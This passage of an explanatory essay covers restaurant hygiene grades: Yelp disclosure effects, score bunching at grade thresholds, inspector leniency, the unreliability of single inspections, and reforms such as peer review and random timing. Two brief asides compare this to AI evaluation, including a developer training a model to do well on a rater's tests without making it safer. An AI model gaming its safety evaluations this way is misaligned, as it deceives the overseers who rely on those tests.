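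As with illness, New York's records do not show how much of the effect came from customers and how much from fines and extra inspections. Fines do not seem essential, since scores rose in Los Angeles without them, but inspectors there were also closing more restaurants.

### The grade follows the restaurant online

Yelp, a review website, can show people a restaurant's hygiene score while they are still choosing where to eat, before they walk to the restaurant and see the card in its window. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2020) studied what happened when Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores in 2013. The scores were already public, so any effect had to come from making them easier to see.

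Dai and Luca used difference-in-differences to compare restaurants that the city classed as poor, meaning a score of 70 or below, with higher-scoring ones. They measured purchase intentions by activity on a restaurant's Yelp page that suggests somebody plans to eat there. Once the scores appeared, purchase intentions for the low scorers fell by 12% relative to the others.

In October 2015 Yelp went further and put a hygiene alert on the pages of 151 low-scoring restaurants. According to Food Safety Magazine, readers had to click a button to acknowledge a message that the restaurant's food safety rating was in the bottom 5% locally. The alert stayed up for six months or until the restaurant received a significantly better rating. Purchase intentions fell by a further 9%.

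The *Online Appendix for Digitizing Disclosure* reports several checks on this result. In other statistical models, the fall was between about 7% and 9%. Restaurants scoring just above the cutoff, from 71 to 75, saw no fall relative to cleaner ones when the alerts began, so the alert itself seems to have deterred customers. Takeout orders through Yelp also appear to have fallen, by about 12% to 15%, but there were far fewer orders to study, and the fall was statistically significant in only one of the two models.

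The alerts also seem to have changed what owners did. After the alerts began, restaurants with a poor score were 11 percentage points less likely to get another at their next inspection, or 23 points less likely in a narrower comparison. Restaurants scoring from 71 to 85, which received no alert, showed no such improvement. This is good evidence that the alerts mattered, although it comes from a small group of restaurants with the lowest scores.

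Dai and Luca found no clear sign that alerts put restaurants out of business. About 11% of the restaurants they followed closed between January 2014 and December 2016. Restaurants with poor review ratings were more likely to close, but restaurants that had ever received a poor hygiene score were not. Most diners probably care more about the food than the inspection.

Louisville, Kentucky, provides evidence on a wider range of restaurants. In June 2013 the city announced it would send its inspection scores to Yelp, after publishing them on its own website for years. *The Effect of Information Salience on Product Quality* (Makofske, 2017) used more than 11,000 inspections to compare independent restaurants with chains, because people are less likely to look up a chain they already know. Relative to chains, independents had 12% to 14% fewer points deducted per inspection and 29% to 37% fewer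 critical violations, the kind most likely to make people ill.

The whole improvement in points appeared at the first inspection after the announcement. Owners apparently acted because they expected to lose customers, without waiting to see whether they would. However, Makofske's method assumes that chains and independents would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If chains had become dirtier for an unrelated reason, that would look like an improvement by independents.

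Putting scores online can also backfire. In *The Costs of Ambiguous Information Disclosure*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined Yelp pages with foot traffic data and found that showing a high hygiene score reduced demand, compared with restaurants whose pages showed no score. They argue that diners confuse the hygiene score with how healthy and tasty the food is, and two randomised experiments support this. A short explanation of what the score meant reduced the confusion. The finding is compatible with the San Francisco results because Dai and Luca compared low scores with high ones. A high-scoring restaurant could attract more customers than a low-scoring one and still attract fewer than it would if Yelp showed no scores.

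Websites also add a step where errors can occur. Yelp relied on another company to collect inspection results from government websites and calculate some of the scores, which Marketing Dive raised as a concern. The strongest warnings also reach very few owners. When Yelp extended its alerts to Chicago and Los Angeles, it flagged only the lowest 1% of scores, or about 30 restaurants in Chicago, according to The Columbian's *Yelp launches new hygiene alerts to flag restaurants in Chicago and LA*.

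### When is it worth cleaning up?

All of these pressures can be combined into a simple decision rule. An owner who cares only about money will improve the kitchen if two things are true:

*p* × *L* > *C*, and *C* < *M*

Here *p* is the chance that a lapse in hygiene shows up in the grade, and *L* is the revenue the restaurant loses while the bad grade stands. *C* is the cost of compliance, or keeping the kitchen up to standard all the time. *M* is the cost of managing the grade by other means, such as a quick clean before a reinspection or a legal challenge to the score. The rule also applies outside the food business. An AI developer might likewise choose between making a model safer and training it to do well on the tests that a rater uses.

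In Jin and Leslie's data, an average Los Angeles restaurant loses about $13,000 a year if it has a B instead of an A. Suppose the grade stands for six months, so *L* is $6,500. The remaining numbers are invented for illustration. If the owner lets standards slip, there is a 60% chance that the inspector will take away the A, so the expected loss is 60% of $6,500, or $3,900. Keeping the kitchen up to standard for those six months would cost $2,000 in staff time and repairs, and managing the grade some other way would cost $5,000, so the owner's best choice is to keep the kitchen clean.

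Now suppose the owner can easily get a reinspection. Los Angeles charged $161 for one in 1998. A deep clean and a day of close supervision might cost another $440, and the restaurant would lose about $500 in revenue during the two weeks the B was in the window. Managing the grade would then cost about $1,100, and the owner would pay it only if the inspector caught the lapse.

| Situation | Chance the lapse shows (*p*) | Revenue lost (*L*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Compliance (*C*) | Managing the grade (*M*) | Cheapest choice |
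|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | $6,500 | $3,900 | $2,000 | $5,000 | Keep the kitchen clean |
| Inspectors miss most lapses | 20% | $6,500 | $1,300 | $2,000 | $5,000 | Accept the risk of a B |
| Regulars ignore the grade | 60% | $1,300 | $780 | $2,000 | $5,000 | Accept the risk of a B |
| Reinspection is easy | 60% | $6,500 | $3,900 | $2,000 | $1,100 | Clean up for the reinspection, then let standards slip |

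In the last case, customers care as much as in the first, and inspectors are just as good at finding problems. The restaurant will probably display an A for most of the six months, but its everyday hygiene will be no better than if the city had never introduced grades.

The rule overstates an owner's incentive to improve in one respect, because it counts lost revenue rather than lost profit. A restaurant with fewer customers also buys less food and may need fewer staff. If the owner loses only 40 cents for every dollar of lost revenue, the expected loss in the starting case falls from $3,900 to $1,560, and it is no longer worth spending $2,000 to avoid it. Fines and extra visits strengthen the incentive, since an owner should add their cost to *L*, and for some owners pride strengthens it too.

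Making grades more visible increases *L*, which helps when owners are ignoring the grade. It does not help when managing the grade is cheaper than compliance, because both protect the extra revenue at stake. A restaurant that takes in $3 million a year and would lose 5% of its revenue with a B would lose $75,000 over six months. That gives its owner a strong reason to want an A, but an equally strong reason to look for a cheap way around a B. New York's fine for failing to post a grade was $1,000, which Food Safety News' *The ABCs of New York City's Restaurant Grades* calls a drop in the bucket for a busy, expensive restaurant.

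New York also let owners contest a B or C at a tribunal and post a "Grade Pending" sign until the hearing. Meltzer and colleagues report that after grading began, restaurants with those grades became much more likely to get their scores improved on appeal. Some appeals may have corrected inspectors' mistakes. But a posted grade makes a successful appeal more valuable whether or not the inspector was right.

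Cities can make the grade harder to manage as well as more visible. Under Los Angeles's limit of one such reinspection in twelve months, a restaurant with two routine inspections a year could replace one bad grade but not a second. For the other half of the year, its owner would again have to choose between spending $2,000 on hygiene and accepting an expected loss of $3,900.

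## Why do almost all restaurants end up with an A?

San Diego County has graded restaurants since 1947. Ho downloaded the county's inspection records and found that in November 2011, of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B, none had a C, and the rest had an A. Customers choosing where to eat can't learn much from a grade that 99.9% of restaurants share, though county officials had said that customers "quickly learn the usefulness of the grade." Similarly, people learn little about an AI model from a safety test that nearly every model passes.

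San Diego's many As could reflect kitchens that have become very clean over sixty years, or they could reflect grade inflation, which is a rise in the share of top grades that better conditions do not explain. The scores give some reason to suspect inflation. A restaurant needs 90 points for an A, and among all the food businesses that the county scored, 703 had exactly 90 points and two had 89.

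This is bunching, a pile-up of scores just on the favourable side of a threshold. Inspectors deduct points for many small things, such as a missing hair net, so one would normally expect about as many 89s as 90s.

Bunching explains why San Diego has hardly any Bs, but it doesn't explain most of the As. The 703 businesses with exactly 90 points were 6% of those scored, so even if all of them had deserved a B, about 94% would still have reached 90. Most restaurants have an A because the average score is 96, well above the threshold. That average may reflect clean kitchens or generally lenient inspectors. We can't tell which from bunching, because inspectors who are equally lenient with everyone don't cause scores to cluster at 90.

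The effect of letter grades is easier to see in New York, because inspectors there had scored restaurants on points for years before the city posted grades. A score of 13 is the worst that still earns an A. Before grading, 1,424 inspections ended with 13 points and 1,784 with 14. Afterwards, 3,923 ended with 13 and 1,416 with 14. The ratio of 13s to 14s rose from 0.8 to 2.8.

Ho found similar jumps in other places with letter grades. The share of restaurants with an A was 94% in Louisville, 97% in South Carolina and 99% in the North Carolina counties he studied. El Paso, Austin and Seattle gave restaurants scores but no grades at the time, and their scores showed little sign of a jump, even at the cutoffs for reinspection or closure. So the letter grades seem to cause the jumps.

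### Clean kitchens or kind inspectors?

The innocent explanation is that owners clean up just enough to get an A and then stop, since further improvement would not change the grade. The alternative is that inspectors give an A to restaurants that narrowly miss it. An inspector might find 11 points' worth of problems and write down 10.

In the first case, the A is accurate, but only barely. In the second, the posted grade is wrong, and the owner has paid nothing to get it. In the owners' decision rule, a friendly inspector reduces *M*, the cost of managing the grade, to almost zero for any restaurant near the cutoff.

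Inspectors have reasons to round scores up even without bribes. A B can lead to an argument with the owner and a second visit. One San Diego inspector told the *Los Angeles Times* in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but that this inspector usually gave the restaurant a warning instead, calling it "a judgment call." A county grand jury later looked into San Diego's many As and found that 48 inspectors were responsible for 12,000 businesses and were under heavy pressure to keep up with routine visits.

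According to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Los Angeles Gets Tough With Health Inspection Scores*, many restaurants have leases, and possibly loan agreements, that require them to keep an A. An inspector who deducts one more point might therefore put the owner in breach of contract, as well as drive away customers.

As Ho acknowledges, a chart of scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both produce the same pile-up. But an owner decides how clean to keep the kitchen before the inspection, without knowing exactly what the inspector will find, while the inspector knows the running total when deciding whether to write down the next problem. If inspectors treat the same problem differently depending on that total, they are probably responsible for at least part of the bunching.

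### Missing violations in Las Vegas

Matthew Makofske, the economist who studied Louisville's scores on Yelp, used this idea to test inspectors in Las Vegas. His paper *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior* (2022) analysed about 109,000 routine inspections by the Southern Nevada Health District between July 2011 and March 2020.

Inspectors there start at zero and add demerits. A critical violation, which relates directly to protecting people from illness or injury, adds five demerits, and a major violation adds three. A minor violation added one until the end of 2012. A restaurant gets an A with up to 10 demerits, a B with 11 to 20 and a C with 21 to 40. The district shuts down a restaurant with more than 40.

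Suppose an inspector finds two critical violations, which give the restaurant 10 demerits, still an A. The inspector then notices one minor violation. If the inspector records it, the total becomes 11 and the restaurant gets a B. The owner has to pay $118, and the district must reinspect within 15 business days. If the restaurant gets more than 10 demerits again at the reinspection, its grade drops to a C. The inspector can prevent all of this by not recording the minor violation.

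In January 2013 the district stopped giving demerits for minor violations, though inspectors still had to record them. The district made the change to concentrate on the risks that cause illness.

| What the inspector finds | Result before 2013 | Result from 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Two critical violations | 10 demerits, A | 10 demerits, A |
| Two critical and one minor | 11 demerits, B, $118 fee and a reinspection | 10 demerits, A |
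| Two critical and three minor | 13 demerits, B, $118 fee and a reinspection | 10 demerits, A |
| One critical and one minor | 6 demerits, A | 5 demerits, A |

After the change, an inspector could no longer help a restaurant by ignoring a minor violation. The later records therefore show how many minor violations inspectors normally report alongside a given number of serious ones. The relationship is steady, and dirtier kitchens have more of both. Before 2013, restaurants with six or fewer demerits from critical and major violations were unlikely to lose their A over minor ones, and their records from that period follow nearly the same pattern.

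In the older records, inspectors left out more minor violations as the demerits for serious ones approached the threshold. Makofske estimates that they failed to report about a third of minor violations when the serious ones came to eight demerits, about 45% at nine, and 90% at exactly 10. His figures imply that inspections with 10 serious demerits should have turned up about two minor violations each, but inspectors recorded only about one for every five such inspections.

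Customers would see the same misleading A whether inspectors saw the violations and decided not to write them down or stopped looking for them, and some inspectors may have done each. Minor violations come last on the inspection form, so an inspector who had already reached 10 demerits could have hurried through the final part.

This pattern is hard to explain by owners aiming for the threshold. An owner would have to tolerate two critical violations while eliminating the minor ones, and any further critical or major violation would still lose the restaurant its A. The district also lowers a restaurant's grade by one letter if it commits the same critical or major violation at two inspections in a row, so an owner could not use the same violations each time. Among restaurants with several inspections before 2013 that had earned an A this close to the threshold, 86% had done so only once.

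Makofske found the same kind of gap near 20 demerits, the limit for a B, and few owners would plan that carefully for a B. Every threshold in Las Vegas is a multiple of 10, but no letter changes at 30 demerits, so 30 served as a natural placebo test. The pattern does not appear there.

The practice was common. Of 40 inspectors with enough visits to analyse separately, 33 reported significantly fewer minor violations when the letter grade was at stake.

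The 90% figure applies only to minor violations in inspections that had reached exactly 10 demerits, not to everything Las Vegas inspectors saw. The district made a few other changes in 2013, such as removing two minor violations from the form. Makofske accounts for these, and the results barely change when he leaves out 2013. His method cannot show whether inspectors also overlooked serious violations, which would matter much more for health.

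### Two points or four in Los Angeles

Los Angeles inspectors can also be lenient in how many points they deduct. Most violations have a fixed deduction, but for eleven, inspectors deduct either two or four points depending on how serious they judge the problem to be. Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, studied this choice in 140,163 inspections between October 2014 and September 2016 and found that the most common score was exactly 90.

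If a restaurant has already lost eight points when the inspector sees a cook wash badly, a two-point deduction leaves it with 90 and an A, while a four-point deduction leaves it with 88 and a B. A cleaner restaurant that has lost only four points would get an A either way, with 94 or 92. The cleaner restaurant should, if anything, be more likely to deserve the lighter deduction. But Makofske found that restaurants on the edge of a better letter were 28% to 40% more likely to get the lighter deduction.

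This happened with all eleven violations, including failure to wash hands properly. An owner trying to save money would be unlikely to choose that one, because it costs little to avoid and staff could easily correct it while an inspector watches. The suspicious scores also clustered in certain parts of the county, which suggests that the same inspectors were involved.

Makofske estimates that inspectors may have raised the letter in as many as 5,921 inspections. That is about 4% of the total, but more than a quarter of those where the choice between two and four points decided the grade. Rounding up therefore seems common near the threshold, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the county's As.

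The county had known about the bunching for years. Jin and Leslie had noticed it after the grade cards arrived, and inspectors had told them in interviews about great pressure from restaurant owners. According to the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health, a county supervisor's motion in June 2015 led to a review of the grading system. One result was the three-point surcharge for two or more major violations, which the county announced in 2016 and began applying in January 2017.

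*Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) treats the surcharge as the county's response to the bunching and examines what inspectors did next. The new rule put the letter grade at risk in some inspections where it had been safe. Suppose a restaurant has lost four points for a major violation and two for something smaller, leaving 94. The inspector then finds another problem that could count as minor or major.

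| How the inspector classes the second problem | Before 2017 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (two points) | 92, A | 92, A |
| Major (four points) | 90, A | 87 after the surcharge, B |

Before 2017, the restaurant could keep its A even if the inspector called the problem major, but under the new rule the same decision would mean a B. Makofske used difference-in-differences to compare inspections in which the surcharge newly put the letter grade at risk with very similar ones in which it did not. He estimates that this risk made inspectors use the lighter deduction 46% more often. If they had previously chosen it half the time, they would now choose it 73% of the time.

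The county increased the penalty for serious violations, and inspectors responded by recording more of them as minor. The heavier penalty may still have lowered some grades, but it also made the records of serious violations less accurate.

Some inspectors paid close attention to the letter, while others seemed to ignore it. Makofske found that those who ignored it gave the lighter deduction fairly often, whether or not the grade depended on it. The inspectors most sensitive to the letter were stricter in general and may have been more reliable overall, but they made an exception when a few points would lower a restaurant's grade. A health department that used bunching to identify and replace bad inspectors might therefore lose some of its best staff.

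### Second chances and lower thresholds

A city's rules can also increase the number of As, even if every inspector scores accurately. In San Diego, an owner with a bad grade could pay $142 an hour for a reinspection and possibly a new grade within thirty days. Ho found 62 graded restaurants that had scored below 90 at some point in the previous four and a half years. Half of them were back above 90 within a week, and nearly a quarter within a day, so customers often had little time to see the lower grade.

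Quick regrading helps explain why the few Bs that inspectors gave were almost never on display. It doesn't explain why inspectors gave 703 scores of 90 but only two of 89, because far too few restaurants used it.

New York's automatic reinspections also give restaurants a second chance at an A. In the first year of grading, 39% of restaurants earned an A at the first visit. Of those that scored in the B range, 38% earned an A at the second. The city's health department presented this as evidence that restaurants improved between visits. Ho points out that the numbers would be much the same if every inspection awarded an A at random 40% of the time.

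If 39% of restaurants in such a lottery win an A at the first attempt and 39% of the rest win one at the second, about 63% end up with an A, although no kitchen has become cleaner. The city was reporting that 69% of its restaurants had achieved an A. New York's inspections are not really a lottery, but an official who sees the share of As rise after a second visit should not assume that hygiene has improved.

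New York's inspection schedule also raises the number of As on display. Suppose 60% of inspections end in an A and 40% in a B. Because inspectors return to B restaurants twice as often, an A stays up twice as long as a B, and about 75% of restaurants show an A at any given time. Ho found that the share of As among each month's new grades stayed roughly level after grading began, while the share of restaurants holding an A kept growing.

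Second visits also take up inspectors' time. Before grading, between 8% and 15% of New York's inspections were follow-up visits to restaurants that had done very badly. Afterwards the figure was below 5%, and 58% of the new reinspections went to restaurants in the B range. The city was also trying to hire twenty more inspectors and had shortened the wait before the worst restaurants' next routine inspection, so those restaurants may have lost less attention than the drop in follow-up visits would imply. Still, inspectors were spending many visits deciding whether fairly clean restaurants deserved an A. Ho suggests that rounding up a borderline score could be sensible, because it frees the inspector to visit a more dangerous kitchen.

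The simplest way to create more As is to lower the threshold. Louisville required 93 points for an A from 2002 to 2010. The city reduced this to 90 in January 2011 and to 85 that September. A restaurant with 86 points would have missed an A in December 2010 and earned one nine months later without improving anything. When the threshold moved from 93 to 90, the pile-up of scores moved with it, which is further evidence that either owners or inspectors were aiming for the threshold.

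North Carolina made an A easier to get by giving restaurants up to two bonus points for food safety training that other places required. A restaurant could therefore score 102 out of 100.

### What a city can do about it

Makofske recommends posting the score beside the letter, as Georgia does. Customers would then see that an 89 and a 90 are almost the same, so owners would have less to gain from one extra point. This seems worth doing, but it is unlikely to stop the bunching on its own. Ho's survey of grading systems lists North Carolina among the places that post both, and scores there still bunch at the threshold. Leases that require an A also make the letter valuable, whatever number appears next to it. If a city posted only the score, the threshold would disappear, but Kim and Martin's work in San Francisco suggests that many customers would misread the number.

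Fixing the deduction for each violation would take away the Los Angeles inspectors' choice between two points and four, but it could make the records less informative. Las Vegas already had fixed deductions, and its inspectors left violations off the form instead. A Los Angeles record at least shows that the inspector found a problem, even if it understates how serious the problem was.

Ho suggests further limiting inspectors' discretion by having them check a small, random set of things that are easy to measure, such as the temperature of three randomly chosen foods. A thermometer reading would be harder to fudge than an opinion about whether a surface looks clean. But a short random check would miss many hazards, so a city would probably still need full inspections.

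Las Vegas partly solved this problem by no longer counting minor violations towards the grade. Inspectors then had no reason to hide them and began recording them again. But because the posted grade no longer reflects minor violations, owners who care only about the letter have less reason to fix them.

A city with too many As could also raise the threshold. Ho proposes raising San Diego's from 90 points to 95, which would give customers more B-graded restaurants to avoid. But the average score is 96, so many more restaurants would be within a point or two of losing their A, and inspectors would be tempted to round up far more often than they are at 90.

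Sending a different inspector can also help. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that new inspectors in Florida reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after adjusting for how strict each inspector usually was. They attribute this to inspectors looking more closely the first time they see a kitchen. Rotating inspectors should make the records more complete, but a new inspector still knows where the threshold is.

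King County, which includes Seattle, began grading restaurants on a curve in 2017. The rating is based on a restaurant's average points for the most serious violations over its last four routine inspections, according to King County. The health department compares that average with those of other restaurants in the area, usually the same ZIP code. Only the top half in any area can be rated "excellent", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *New faces for restaurant ratings, food safety in King County*. This makes a result like San Diego's 99.9% impossible. Averaging also weakens the effect of rounding up, since an inspector who ignores one point on one visit changes the average by only a quarter of a point.

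The county used a curve mainly because some inspectors are stricter than others, and restaurants in the same area tend to have the same inspector. *Food safety rating on a curve* (2017), from the department's news site Public Health Insider, explains that inspectors change areas about every three years. When a strict inspector and a lenient one swap areas, the scores tend to swap too, which is good evidence that inspectors cause at least some of the differences in scores between neighbourhoods. The county has also tried to reduce those differences directly, and *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* (2021) reports on a randomised trial there in which inspectors reviewed one another's work.

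But the curve can be hard to defend to a restaurant owner. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, found a restaurant rated "excellent" in one ZIP code whose score would have earned only "good" in the next one. The county set separate cut-offs for each of its 87 ZIP codes. Sarah Schacht, who had campaigned for the county to post inspection results, told Seattle Weekly that this was her main objection to the new signs. The department replied in Public Health Insider (2018) that the different cut-offs correct for differences between inspectors and make the ratings fairer.

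They do so only if the inspector is the reason an area scores badly. If the restaurants in one ZIP code really are dirtier, the curve hides the difference, and a customer there may choose an "excellent" restaurant that would be rated only "good" a few streets away. The curve also hides changes over time. If every restaurant in an area halved its violations and the county recalculated the cut-offs, the signs in the windows would stay the same.

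## How much does one inspection say about the months that follow?

Ho found that scored inspections were on average 151 days apart in New York and 184 in San Diego, so customers often rely on a posted grade that is several months old. An old grade helps them only if restaurants that do well at one inspection tend to do well at the next. A safety test of an AI model can also go out of date when the developer changes the model.

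Ho compared consecutive routine inspections of the same San Diego restaurants and found that the first score explained about a quarter of the variation in the second. A restaurant that scored one point higher than another at the first inspection scored, on average, about half a point higher at the next.

Among 14,552 New York restaurants that had at least two routine inspections in the first year and a half of letter grades, the first score explained less than 2% of the variation in the second. A restaurant that did ten points worse than another at the first inspection did only about one and a half points worse at the second, on average.

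| Result of one routine inspection | Chance of a good score at the next one |
|---|---|
| San Diego, 95 points or more | 80% (95 or more) |
| San Diego, below 95 points | 47% (95 or more) |
| New York, A range | 37% (A range) |
| New York, B range | 27% (A range) |
| New York, C range | 20% (A range) |

A New York restaurant that scored in the A range was almost twice as likely as one in the C range to score in the A range at its next inspection, but it still had a 63% chance of scoring outside that range.

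Some restaurants' scores varied widely from one inspection to the next. Per Se, which has three Michelin stars, got 23 points at a routine inspection, 8 points and an A at the reinspection, and 41 points at the next routine inspection. Mamoun's Falafel, a small, popular restaurant in Greenwich Village, went from 59 points to 5, and its next four scores were 16, 9, 27 and 26.

Ho checked whether something other than the inspections could explain the result. Reinspections predicted each other no better, and neither did inspections from before the city introduced grades. Appeals didn't explain it either, since the scores were just as erratic before the hearings as after. Ho also analysed 434,418 routine inspections from eight other places, and none had scores as inconsistent as New York's. In North Carolina, one score explained almost half of the variation in the next.

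Consistent scores can still be wrong. If the same lenient inspector visits a restaurant every time, its scores will be similar whatever the kitchen is like. Inspectors can also look up the previous result, which may influence them. But New York's inspectors could look it up too, so this doesn't explain why their scores were so much less consistent than San Diego's.

San Diego's scores contained useful information, but the county turned almost all of them into the same letter. In New York, plenty of restaurants posted Bs and Cs, but customers could learn little from those grades about how a restaurant would do at its next inspection.

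Customers care more about getting ill than about the next score, and illness is harder to predict. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* compares 57 King County inspections that came before a probable or confirmed case of foodborne illness with 51,757 that did not. The restaurants linked to illness averaged 18.4 points for critical violations, against about 10 for the rest. This clear difference is more encouraging than the Tennessee study, which found none. But a cut-off that flagged half of the restaurants linked to illness would also flag 33% to 39% of the others, which means roughly 600 to 700 false alarms for every correct warning.

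### Thirty-one mouse droppings

New York's scores could be erratic because kitchens there change a lot from month to month, because inspectors arrive on good or bad days, or because different inspectors score the same kitchen differently. Customers are equally badly informed in each case, but the city would need a different solution. Inspectors should visit more often if kitchens change quickly, but if inspectors disagree, the city should first try to make them more consistent.

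Ho suspects that the scoring form is responsible. New York's inspectors could choose from 68 scored violations and San Diego's from 48, mostly because New York split the same problems into smaller categories. San Diego had one violation for rodents, insects and other animals, worth two or four points. New York had separate violations for rats, mice, roaches and flies, each worth 5, 6, 7, 8 or 28 points. In New York, 30 fresh mouse droppings in one area counted for six points and 31 for seven.

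The range of points was also wider. A New York inspector could give anywhere from 2 to 28 points for badly installed plumbing, and a restaurant needs a total of 13 or fewer for an A.

A New York inspector might find a few mouse droppings, some flies and a dirty shelf in a kitchen. The droppings might add six points to the restaurant's score and the flies five. The inspector can add between two and five points for the shelf, so the total can be anything from 13, an A, to 16, a B. In San Diego, the inspector would deduct two or four points for the droppings and flies together and one for the shelf. The restaurant would have at least 95 points left and would get an A either way.

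An inspector with a full day of visits is unlikely to count droppings as carefully as New York's rule requires, even though the rule as written leaves no room for judgment. Each extra category also gives two inspectors another chance to disagree.

The other places in Ho's survey give this explanation some support. All eight had much simpler scoring forms than New York. Only Florida was nearly as inconsistent, and its inspectors had more than a thousand possible violations to choose from, although its form listed just 68. Los Angeles used a form like San Diego's and had similarly consistent scores, even though its inspectors specialised less in restaurants. Ho also cites research on American nursing homes, where professional raters agreed when they used a few criteria but not when they used the long list in the regulations.

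Still, ten places are too few to settle the question, because New York differed in other ways. Its restaurant market may change faster, and its scoring system was newer. It also collected more than $30 million a year in penalties, which could have encouraged inspectors to find violations, though Ho found no consistent link between penalties and erratic scores elsewhere. Ho accepts that the cause will remain uncertain until somebody tests a simpler form in New York.

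### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

The evidence that inspectors differ is stronger. In 2009 New York's comptroller, who audits city departments, looked at the 67 inspectors who had each done more than a hundred restaurant inspections in a year. According to Ho, some gave an average of 15 points and others an average of 50. The city was supposed to assign inspectors at random, so they should have seen similar kitchens. In Santa Clara County, California, one inspector reported 442 major violations while another reported none.

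In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) tested a remedy with a randomised trial in King County. Half of the county's food inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, filled in their forms separately and then compared them. The county used the disagreements to decide what to cover in weekly training.

The inspectors disagreed in about 60% of these visits, although they were looking at the same kitchen at the same time. Ho reports that two inspectors watched staff at one restaurant make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation.

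The inspectors were more reliable on any single question than the 60% figure suggests. The form listed 52 possible violations. If two inspectors agreed on each one 98% of the time, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would still differ on at least one in about 65% of visits. But one disagreement can change the grade when a restaurant is close to a threshold.

The trial also compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff carried out alone. Inspectors in the peer review group recorded 17% to 19% more violations than those in the control group. Ho explains that most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the group became more consistent. This pattern suggests that the lenient inspectors had been missing or ignoring real problems, although recording more violations does not prove that an inspector is more accurate.

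King County made peer review permanent, but *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that large differences between inspectors remained.

The trial also shows why a change in scores can be misleading. If a city posted grades and trained its inspectors in the same year, restaurants would appear to get dirtier, even if their kitchens stayed the same. Jin and Lee found in Florida that inspectors look less closely when they return to a familiar kitchen, so a restaurant may get a better grade without being any cleaner.

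Posting the ratings seems to have made King County's inspectors more lenient. When the county introduced its signs, it also hired independent inspectors, partly trained by the FDA, to observe restaurants without giving the owners a report. Ho and Elias found that the county's own inspectors began citing fewer critical violations, while the independent inspectors saw no appreciable change in the practices that cause illness. This is some of the best evidence that public ratings can distort the inspections behind them, because the independent inspections had no effect on the ratings.

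### The last visit of the day

Even the same inspector may be stricter in the morning than in the late afternoon. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food safety inspections and found that inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive visit in a day, or about 12% fewer at the fifth visit than at the first. Inspectors also cited about 5% fewer violations when a visit was likely to keep them at work past their usual finishing time.

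Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors left the cleaner restaurants until last and found that this did not explain the decline. They attribute it to tiredness, since a strict inspection takes more effort. An inspector has to look inside walk-in freezers, wait to watch the staff work, and write up any problems.

A clean restaurant may also get a slightly worse score because the inspector has just come from a dirty one. For every additional violation that inspectors found at one restaurant, they cited about 1.5% more violations at the next. They also became stricter after visiting a restaurant that had got worse since its last inspection, but they did not become more lenient after visiting one that had improved.

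These scheduling effects are much smaller than the difference between a New York inspector who averages 15 points and one who averages 50. But a department could easily reduce the scheduling problem, for example by visiting its riskiest restaurants first.

### More visits, and less warning

A city can also reduce the effect of one inspector or one bad day by combining several inspections. A rough calculation shows how much this might help. Suppose every restaurant has a steady standard of hygiene, and the errors in different inspections are unrelated. If *r* is the correlation between two single inspections, the average of *k* inspections explains this share of the variation in the next score:

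*k* × *r*² ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

One inspection explained about 24% of the variation in later scores in San Diego (*r* of about 0.49) and at most 2% in New York (*r* of at most about 0.14).

| Inspections averaged | Share of next score explained, San Diego | Share of next score explained, New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 2% |
| 2 | 32% | 4% |
| 4 | 39% | 6% |
| 8 | 43% | 8% |

The first few extra inspections help most in San Diego. In New York, even eight inspections predict the next score badly, partly because that score will be unreliable too. On the same assumptions, New York's inspectors would need about six visits to learn as much about a restaurant's usual standard as San Diego's learn in one. So it would make sense for New York to improve its inspections before paying for many more.

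More visits might make restaurants cleaner as well as easier to judge. Ibanez and Toffel cite research on other workplaces where conditions kept improving with successive inspections, as managers fixed the problems inspectors found. The FDA recommends at least two restaurant inspections a year, but Ho notes that most health departments do fewer.

New York's inspectors do not announce the day of a reinspection, but owners know that it will usually come within about a month, so they can keep the kitchen unusually clean until then. Ho found that reinspections turned up about 0.6 fewer violations than routine inspections, and that reinspection scores clustered much more sharply just inside the limit for an A.

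The warning may not account for that whole difference, because the owners had also just received a list of what to fix. Chance plays a part as well, since some of the restaurants the city reinspects were unlucky the first time.

Owners can also predict when they are unlikely to be inspected. A New York restaurant that does well at a routine inspection will not normally have another for about a year. In the decision rule for owners, *p*, the chance that a lapse shows up in the grade, is therefore close to zero for months at a time.

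Ho recommends truly random timing. An inspector might come back at any point between one day and 365 days after the last visit, or within six months if the restaurant is high-risk. An owner could then never count on a few months without an inspection. The wait between visits would average about six months, so a city that now inspects once a year would need roughly twice as many visits.

### Where New York's inspectors went

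New York used many of its visits to settle grades, and follow-up visits to its worst restaurants became a much smaller part of the inspectors' work. Every 100 routine inspections led to about 67 full reinspections, about 39 of them at restaurants in the B range.

Before grading, a restaurant with 28 points or more could expect a compliance visit every 15 to 45 days until inspectors confirmed that it had fixed its problems. Under the new system, it got a reinspection after about a month and its next routine inspection 90 to 150 days after that. The city could still make compliance visits in between, but it made far fewer. Ho argues that one reinspection cannot fully replace the old series of visits.

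Ho also raises a good objection to this criticism. If New York's scores are mostly noise, restaurants in the B and C ranges may not be very different, so moving visits from one group to the other may do little harm. The odds at the next inspection, 27% and 20%, are close. But most of the restaurants that inspectors had to shut down had very bad scores, so the scores did identify some dangerous kitchens. Losing a follow-up visit is most likely to matter at those kitchens.

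The reinspections also gave customers very little information. Inspectors made a second full visit to decide on a letter grade that poorly predicted the restaurant's next score.

### Grading a longer record

New York's Golden Apple award went to restaurants that passed two annual inspections in a row with no critical violations and fewer than four general ones. The award fell out of use after the city introduced letter grades, which depend on a single inspection.

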